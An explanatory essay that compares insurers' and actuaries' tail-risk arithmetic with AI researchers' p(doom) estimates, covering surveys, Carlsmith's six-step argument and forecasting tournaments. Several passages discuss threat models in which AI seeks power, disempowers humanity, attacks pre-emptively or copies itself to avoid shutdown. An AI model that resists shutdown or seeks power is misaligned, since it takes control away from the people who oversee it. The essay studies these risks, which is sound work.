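# How insurers, actuaries and traders reason about tail risk, compared with AI researchers' p(doom) estimates

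## The terms and arithmetic of rare catastrophes

Tail risk is the risk of a rare outcome that is far worse than usual. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve, where the extreme results lie. A reinsurer's "1-in-200-year loss", for example, is the loss it has a 0.5% chance of reaching or exceeding in a given year. AI researchers use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. A researcher may put it at 10%.

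Both figures are probabilities of disaster, but people make and use them differently. The reinsurer gets its figure from a model of storms and buildings. That figure applies to a single year and helps determine how much capital the firm holds (European rules use the same 0.5% level). The researcher's figure comes from judgement, may cover a decade, a century or no stated period, and has no contract depending on it.

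An insurer takes a premium and promises to pay for specified losses. A reinsurer insures the insurers, mostly against their bad years. Actuaries estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be, while underwriters decide which risks to accept, on what terms and at what price. Macro traders buy and sell bonds, currencies and share indices according to their view of whole economies, which has to include the chance of a crash.

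These groups use the word "catastrophe" differently. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, notes that insurers call a risk catastrophic when losses start at some hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas people in AI policy often use the phrase for harm to whole societies. The meaning of "doom" also varies. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' September 2026 explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

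### Frequency, severity and the exceedance curve

Actuaries split a risk into frequency (how often an event happens) and severity (how much it costs when it does). Suppose an insurer covers houses on one stretch of coast and, for simplicity, that at most one damaging storm strikes in any year.

| Loss in the year | Chance in a year | Contribution to the average | Chance of losing at least this much | Return period |
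|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0 | – | – |
| $10 million | 7% | $0.7 million | 10% | 10 years |
| $50 million | 2% | $1.0 million | 3% | 33 years |
| $200 million | 0.6% | $1.2 million | 1% | 100 years |
| $500 million | 0.3% | $1.5 million | 0.4% | 250 years |
| $1,000 million | 0.1% | $1.0 million | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

The third column lists each possible loss multiplied by its yearly probability. Its total, $5.4 million, is the expected annual loss. Multiplying frequency by severity gives the same answer, since a storm comes in 10% of years and costs $54 million on average. Sly and Ma (2013) warn in *Modeling Fundamentals* that this average should not be mistaken for the loss to expect every year. The insurer here loses nothing in nine years out of ten, but it still has to collect at least $5.4 million a year, plus its expenses, or it will eventually run out of money.

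The two largest storms account for $2.5 million of that average, or 46%. The chance that neither occurs in fifty years is about 82%, so an insurer that set its premium by averaging fifty years of its own claims would probably have no record of the events behind nearly half its expected cost. Actuaries therefore use simulated years as well as real ones. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) describes the standard output of a catastrophe model, a long list of simulated years with the storms in each and the loss from each storm.

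The fourth column is the exceedance curve, which gives the yearly probability of losing at least a given amount. One divided by that probability is the return period. In practice there are two versions of the curve, one for the largest single event of the year and one for the year's total, and Homer and Li say that people often confuse them. If a $200 million storm and a $500 million storm hit in the same year, the largest event is $500 million and the total is $700 million. A firm looks at the largest event when it buys reinsurance for each storm separately, but it needs the total to judge whether it will survive the year. The two curves are identical if there is never more than one storm a year.

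Managers use the curve to set limits. *Insurance Industry Catastrophe Management Practices*, a monograph for actuaries, gives the example of an insurer that will tolerate a loss of $100 million "likely to be exceeded only once in 100 years". The coastal insurer just meets that limit, because its chance of losing more than $100 million is exactly 1%.

Value at risk expresses the same idea from the other side. It is the loss that a firm will stay within, with a stated probability, over a stated period. The coastal insurer loses $50 million or less in 99% of years and $200 million or less in 99.6%, so its value at risk at the 99.5% level is $200 million. That is its 1-in-200 loss. (With so few rows the 1-in-200 level falls between two of them; a real model has thousands.)

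Value at risk leaves out how bad the remaining years are. Tail value at risk measures this by averaging the losses that exceed the value at risk. Here those losses come from the $500 million storm and the $1 billion storm. The smaller storm is three times as likely, so the average is $625 million. If the worst storm cost $10 billion instead, the value at risk would stay at $200 million, but the tail value at risk would rise to almost $2.9 billion and the expected annual loss to $14.4 million.

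P(doom) is a single point at the far end of an exceedance curve. It gives the chance of one extreme severity but not the chances of lesser losses, including the smaller AI disasters that an insurer might pay for. There is also no agreed dollar figure for extinction, so an actuary could not compute an expected annual loss or a tail value at risk from p(doom).

### From one year to many

A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that this chance is the same whatever happened the year before. The agency adds that a house in the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

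The calculation behind the 26% connects insurers' yearly figures with researchers' long-range ones. Call the yearly probability *h*, the hazard rate: the probability that the event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*. The chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The probability *P* that the event happens at some point in those years is whatever remains:

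P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Turned round, the formula gives the yearly hazard that a long-range probability implies:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 5% probability of catastrophe over 100 years corresponds to a constant annual probability *h* of about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,950, because the hundredth root of 0.95 is about 0.99949. Dividing 5% by 100 gives 1 in 2,000, which is close enough, but this shortcut fails when the probability is large. For 75% over ten years, division gives 7.5% a year, while the correct figure is about 13%.

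The time horizon of a p(doom) estimate matters as much as the percentage. A p(doom) of 10% is a yearly hazard of about 1 in 950 if it covers a century, and about 1 in 95 if it covers a decade. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites surveys in which the median AI researcher answers 5% to 10%, but nobody can compare such a figure with a return period without knowing how many years it covers.

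Some researchers do name a period. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Spread evenly over the decade, that is at least 1.05% a year, about twice the yearly probability of a reinsurer's 1-in-200 loss. A firm that faces a 1-in-200 chance of a loss each year has a 4.9% chance of suffering it within a decade and a 39% chance within a century.

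### Why the hazard from AI is unlikely to be constant

"Spread evenly" is a large assumption. Hubinger does not appear to make it: Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that he considers current risks low. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarises it, likewise found that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Where the hazard differs from year to year, the chance of getting through is the product of the separate yearly chances:

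P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

Suppose the hazard is zero for five years and constant for the next five. A 10% probability over the decade then requires a hazard of 2.1% in each of the last five years, or about 1 in 48. An underwriter who priced one-year cover at the ten-year average would charge too much in the first five years and half the price that would match the risk in the last five.

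Economists have begun to model how the hazard might change over time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He adds up the monthly hazards to get a cumulative hazard *H*, then converts it to a probability with P = 1 − e^(−H), the continuous version of the formula above. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

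Gan divides the danger in two, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from existing models, grows with their capability, and accumulates the longer they remain in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. A pause in development stops step hazard, but state hazard continues to accumulate. Safety research lowers both. Hurricane risk is different because the chance of a hurricane does not depend on what an insurer's customers decide to build.

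The resulting path can be very steep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts from a 75% probability of catastrophe over a period of full-speed AI development and places three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the whole period lasts 18 months, in which case the average monthly hazard in the last three months is fifteen times the average in the months before. Both papers show how badly an average can describe such a path, but neither is evidence that the danger is that large, because the 75% is also the AI Futures Project's judgement, which Gan uses as an input too.

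*Survivorship curves and existential risk* separates ongoing "state risks" from one-off "transition risks". Under a constant hazard, the chance of survival decays exponentially, so a yearly hazard of 1 in 1,950 means a 5% probability of catastrophe over one century, 40% over ten, and near-certainty over a long enough period. If the danger from AI comes from a transition that humanity passes through once, the probability might stay at 5% over longer periods too. Converting a p(doom) into a yearly rate is still useful for comparing its size with an insurer's figures, but the rate should not be read as a forecast for any particular year.

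### Frequencies, beliefs and prices

A percentage can be an observed frequency or a degree of belief. An observed frequency comes from counting, such as the share of wooden houses that burned last year. A degree of belief, such as p(doom), is how likely a person thinks an event is, even if it has never happened before. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who has put p(doom) at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone offering such estimates is "just giving you their gut feeling", as quoted by Axios.

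A probability can also be estimated from a price, but the price reflects more than the expected loss. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose principal if a defined disaster occurs and earn a higher return in exchange. Suppose the coastal insurer issues a bond that pays 4 percentage points a year more than a safe bond. Its investors lose everything if the insurer's storm losses reach $200 million in a year, which has a 1% chance of happening. Roughly one of the four points covers the expected loss, and the other three compensate investors for bearing the risk. Someone who read the full four points as the market's probability of a loss would overstate the danger fourfold. The price alone does not show how much of the extra return covers the expected loss.

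The reinsurer's 1-in-200 figure is based partly on observed frequency and partly on judgement, because few places have weather records long enough to count such events directly. Even flood estimates have a margin of error. For one river, USGS is 90% confident that the 100-year flood would reach between 20.6 and 22.85 on its scale of river height.

### Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty

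The usual distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, and "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. Champagne makers face risk, because a nearly constant share of their bottles bursts and the loss becomes an ordinary cost of production. Fire insurance turns house owners' losses into a regular cost in the same way, by pooling many owners. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a larger factory has no comparable group. He can still say "seven chances in ten", but that estimate isn't based on a class of cases. Knight thought people confused such estimates with probabilities because both are expressed as proper fractions.

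By that test, p(doom) is much closer to uncertainty than to risk, because there is no set of comparable civilisations to count. But Knight saw a continuum between a uniform group of fire risks and a wholly unique judgement. He also pointed out that a person's past judgements can form a group, so one can check how often that person has been right.

Later writers use "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the probability itself rather than about the outcome. A variation on one of Knight's examples shows the difference. A man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the chances were even. A man who has counted the balls and found equal numbers has to bet the same way, but he has much better grounds for it. Knight conceded that these better grounds make no practical difference in a single case, since each man must act on the best figure he has.

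Insurers rely on selling many policies to turn individual accidents into a steady cost. This can fail in two ways. One event, such as a hurricane hitting a coast, may cause claims on many policies at once, which insurers call accumulation risk. The insurer may also misjudge the probability. If it charges for a 1% hazard and the true figure is 2%, every policy is underpriced, and selling more of them makes the loss larger.

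## How AI researchers arrive at their p(doom) figures

Most AI researchers who state a p(doom) estimate the probability of the whole catastrophe directly. A few divide the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply. Both methods rely on personal judgement, but the second lets other people check and dispute the estimate for each step.

### Direct judgement

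More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest source for probabilities. It reports a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in autumn 2023. In that survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. Opinion may have moved since, though the two surveys asked different people different questions.

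AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question about extinction. In the first, they were asked what probability they put on "future AI advances" causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third used the same wording as the first but added "within the next 100 years". In a separate question, respondents assumed that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to the possible long-run effects, from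 extremely good to extremely bad.

| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one of the ways those advances could cause extinction, but its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers. The means differed much less, at 16.2% and 19.4%, which suggests that part of the gap between the medians comes from people's preference for round numbers.

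The time limit made almost no difference. Respondents either expected any catastrophe to come within a century or gave little thought to the date.

The means are far above most of the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The widely quoted 5% is a median, so it is not directly comparable to an insurer's expected loss, which is a mean.

Wording had larger effects elsewhere in the survey. As a group, respondents put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the 50% date moved to 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of other rare events, such as death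 by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents were that confused. Someone whose real guess was one in a million would probably round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest.

Critics have also suggested that worried researchers were more likely to reply, but three checks count against this as an explanation of the 5% median. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit at the questions about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was still 5% among those who had thought little or very little about the subject. These checks make it likely that 5% was a typical answer in the field in 2023, but they don't show whether it was a good estimate.

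Self-selected groups give much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5% before the event. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and had people choose from ranges of probabilities, so the audience's opinions account for only part of the gap. At a February 2026 summit for leaders in the study of existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

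### Multiplying the steps

The best-known calculation is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems pursuing the wrong objectives take power from humanity by 2070. He assigned a probability to each of the argument's six premises, assuming that the earlier premises were true.

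The first premise is that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy and persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve. The second is that there are strong incentives to build and deploy these systems. The third is that it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, with high-impact results such as more than $1 trillion of damage. The fifth is that the problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. The last is that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it would destroy most of the value humanity's future could have had.

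Carlsmith's probabilities multiply as follows:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The first four numbers multiply to 13.5%, which is roughly the probability Carlsmith gave to AI systems seeking power and doing about $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021, that is a yearly hazard of about 1 in 340. A step-by-step calculation can therefore give a second point on the exceedance curve, at a loss that an insurer could at least express in money.

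Carlsmith called the 5% "highly-unstable" and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Moderate changes to individual steps can produce a revision that large. For example, raising both of the 40% steps to 57% would double the result.

Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Twelve of the published reviews give an overall figure. The figures range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half are 2% or below. The reviews by the philosopher David Thorstad, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project show where the differences arise.

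| Step | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 75% | 30% | 65% | 77% |
| Strong incentives to build and deploy it | 20% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 0.1% | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| Some systems seek power, with high-impact results | 30% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.5% | 30% | 40% | 95% |
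| This is an existential catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 95% | 98% |
| Product of the steps | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 5% | 44% |
| Overall figure stated | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 5% | 65% |

Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's estimates never differ by more than a factor of five on a single step, but the products of their steps differ by a factor of more than 100, because Kokotajlo's estimate is higher on every step and the differences multiply. Thorstad's figure depends mostly on two very low numbers, 0.1% for the difficulty of building safe systems and 0.5% for permanent disempowerment. Someone trying to narrow the gap between Thorstad and the others can therefore see which two subjects to discuss, which would not be possible from a survey answer of "5%".

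### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

Kokotajlo's stated 65% is well above the 44% that comes from multiplying the probabilities he gave each step. He and another reviewer, Nate Soares, worried about what forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy. If a forecaster breaks almost any event into enough steps and gives each a moderate-sounding probability, the product will be small. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, and six at 70% multiply to 12%.

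The product can come out too low because people dislike giving any step 98% or 99%, even when it deserves it. They also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. The fifth probability in Carlsmith's chain assumes that AI systems have already sought power and caused enormous damage, so someone who answers from the standpoint of today's world will probably go too low. The product also leaves out any catastrophe that arrives by a route outside the chain. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the version that Carlsmith posted for comment, objected that the report treats the probability of this one chain as roughly the whole probability of catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI.

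In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objects to the choice of which outcome to break into steps. Carlsmith lists what has to happen for humanity to lose. Lifland would prefer to ask what has to happen for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and Soares made a similar point. Suppose safety requires four things: a technical solution, its adoption by every leading developer, government action against anyone who refuses, and an arrangement that lasts. At 80% each, the chance of getting all four is 41%, so the chance of failing is 59%. Choosing moderate numbers for each step, which lowers the estimate of catastrophe in Carlsmith's chain, raises it here.

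The main reply is that multiplying probabilities does not itself bias an estimate. With the right conditional probabilities, any correct division into steps gives the same answer, and a chain of requirements for safety can overstate the risk just as badly. Carlsmith discussed the problem in the report and added an appendix meant to guard against it. Making the estimate both ways and looking for the cause of any gap is a sensible precaution. Kokotajlo's two figures are useful for this because the 21 points between them are the part of his estimate that the six steps leave out.

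People can also choose the steps to fit a number they already have in mind. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) multiplies four probabilities to illustrate the positions of well-known people, and warns readers not to attribute the values to them. In the scenario linked to the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is very small, one probability is 50% and the other three are 1% each, so the result is below 0.01%. The calculation shows what someone with that p(doom) might believe, but adds no evidence for the belief.

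### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon in a post that put his own p(doom) at more than 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

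Axios listed Hubinger's figure alongside Hinton's 10% to 20%, Elon Musk's estimate of as high as 20%, and a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". These figures are not directly comparable, because Hubinger and Hinton were talking about extinction, while Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes that most of humanity survives.

A person's answer can change a great deal depending on the definition. One participant in the February 2026 summit survey put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. AI Impacts admits that its own question has this weakness. The question combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody knows how much of the 5% represents literal extinction,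 though some written comments suggest the share is low.

People easily lose the time horizon when they repeat a figure. Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a newsletter critical of the claim, but then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030. That shorter period raises the implied yearly hazard from about 1% to 2.6%.

Some figures also depend on conditions that the speaker may leave unstated. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it "without more robust alignment". Someone could agree with him and still have a low p(doom), because they expect safety work to succeed or governments to stop the project. Similarly, Carlsmith's 5% includes a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build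 the relevant systems by 2070. If somebody can, his other estimates imply a risk of about 8%.

Researchers would still disagree even if they all used the same definitions, time horizons and conditions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about the beliefs behind their answers and found that many skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about the central ideas in AI safety. The experts fell into two camps. One, with a low p(doom), saw advanced AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people cannot control. Unfamiliarity with the safety literature may explain some of the low estimates, but the people who know that literature best are not necessarily right, since those who found the danger plausible had more reason to study it.

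Much of the public argument was about whether Hubinger should have given a number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that most people who hear "10%" from the head of a safety team will take it for an expert estimate, even though there is "no established field with a track record" of predicting such events. Axios made the related point that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside it hear the figure as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

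### The case against using the figures in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from the principle that when a state restricts what people may do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, it owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. If the justification is a probability, someone has to be able to explain where it came from.

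One acceptable way to estimate a probability is to use a record of similar events, known as a reference class. A car insurer, for example, can look at past accidents among drivers in the same city. Choosing a different group of drivers might change its estimate by 20%, a difference small enough for the insurer's purposes. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these contains any information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

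A good theory can let forecasters estimate the risk of an event nobody has observed. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate. There is no comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies behave. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

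Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record is no reason to trust a forecaster's p(doom) either, because accuracy on ordinary questions reveals very little about skill with rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. For the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another, the Brier score. These numbers are so large partly because the two forecast different sets of events, and luck in the events outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, the Brier figure would fall to something like a hundred thousand, which is still far too many when the questions take decades to settle.

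They also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment among those who work on safety. Some scoring rules also encourage higher estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to something with a one-in-a-million chance loses almost nothing. The selection argument is plausible for people who work on AI safety but weaker for the 2023 survey. Respondents who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else, though all of them had chosen a career in AI.

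Most defenders of the estimates concede that the numbers are unreliable. AI Impacts argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that regulates a technology or leaves it alone is already acting on a guess about what will happen. The survey also refutes the common assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, even if all its numbers are wrong. Carlsmith offers the more modest defence that a rough number communicates better than a phrase like "significant risk" and makes it easier for others to disagree productively.

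These replies are good reasons to collect and publish the estimates, but they do less to answer Narayanan and Kapoor. The two accept this kind of forecasting as an academic activity and say it may help companies and other private decision-makers. They object to governments imposing burdens based on a particular figure. That objection does not apply to an insurer deciding whether to offer cover, since an insurer is a private decision-maker, but the insurer would face the same lack of records and theory when setting a price.

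Some decisions can be made without a full p(doom) estimate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had long worried more about climate change than about AI, but agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he notes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. The result is the same whether p(doom) is 1% or 20%. But the 0.1%, which represents how much the work would help, is as much a guess as any p(doom).

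## Superforecasters and AI specialists asked the same questions

Most published p(doom) figures come from people who work on AI or on its dangers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to AI specialists and to superforecasters, who are selected for their unusually accurate records on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. Few superforecasters know much about AI, but they are used to thinking in probabilities and checking their forecasts against what happened.

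### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The experts came from several fields, including nuclear weapons and pandemics, and only about 30 answered as AI specialists.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe and describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in groups, superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with other experts. Finally, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts.

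Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to pay forecasters for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the most accurate predictions of others' answers scored highest. The hope is that participants who expect the others to reason carefully will do best by reasoning carefully too. There were also prizes for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

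The median forecasts on AI were:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament called the larger event extinction and the smaller one catastrophe. Neither includes a future in which people survive in large numbers but permanently lose control to AI, so the specialists' 3% covers fewer outcomes than the 5% from the AI Impacts survey, which included disempowerment.

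The specialists' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was about eight times as high. The specialists' figure for extinction was a quarter of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth. As far as one can tell from medians, the two groups therefore had similar views of how likely a catastrophe would be to cause extinction. Most of their disagreement was about what actuaries call frequency, which here means how likely a catastrophe was to happen at all.

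Over the 78 years to 2100, the median extinction forecasts work out to an average yearly risk of about 1 in 2,600 for the specialists and 1 in 20,500 for the superforecasters. Neither group expected the risk to stay constant. The superforecasters' figures imply a risk of roughly 1 in 8 million a year up to 2030 and 1 in 14,000 a year in the second half of the century.

The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, about twice their figure for AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Despite the superforecasters' low forecasts for AI, both groups gave it the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

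### Why months of argument changed so few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. That is odd if the participants were weighing evidence impartially, because each side could see that intelligent, well-informed people disagreed with it. Karger and colleagues think it more likely that people looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where no result would ever embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

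Two participants gave more mundane explanations in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by then, and the other doubted that written comment threads could convey such complicated arguments. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusually committed to the subject. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

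The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates than the rest. In the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among AI specialists and 0.088% among superforecasters. This would be a good reason to lower one's own estimate if people who predict opinions well also predict events well. But the top fifth included only five specialists, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better because of their predictions about other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

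Sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to go after them. They also expected people to keep AI out of critical systems because of the danger. Others replied that people would hand over those systems because AI would run them much more efficiently, and that an AI might attack pre-emptively to avoid being shut down. They said that an AI might only need to succeed once, and mentioned engineered diseases and nuclear weapons as possible means.

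### Sceptics and worried experts

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before the tournament and had too many other questions to think about. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a second study, run in April and May 2023, that gave participants much more time to consider AI risk. They were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other members of the effective altruism community had recommended the worried experts, so they represent a school of thought and not AI researchers in general.

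The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and holding video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started taking notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

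Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, which makes misunderstanding an unlikely cause of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They give an example of how a fairly informative crux works. Someone with a p(doom) of 25% thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their p(doom) will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, has to equal the present estimate:

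0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

A crux can therefore be informative even if nobody can say in advance which way it will change their forecast. One of the best cruxes in the study was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, and a negative one would reassure the experts. For a typical pair with one person from each side, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, leaving about 95% of the disagreement in place.

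The groups were much closer about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans on nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried experts a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But when asked by what year AI would have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried expert said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. A p(doom) that stops at 2100 therefore leaves out most of the risk the sceptics expect, while including nearly all of the risk the worried experts expect.

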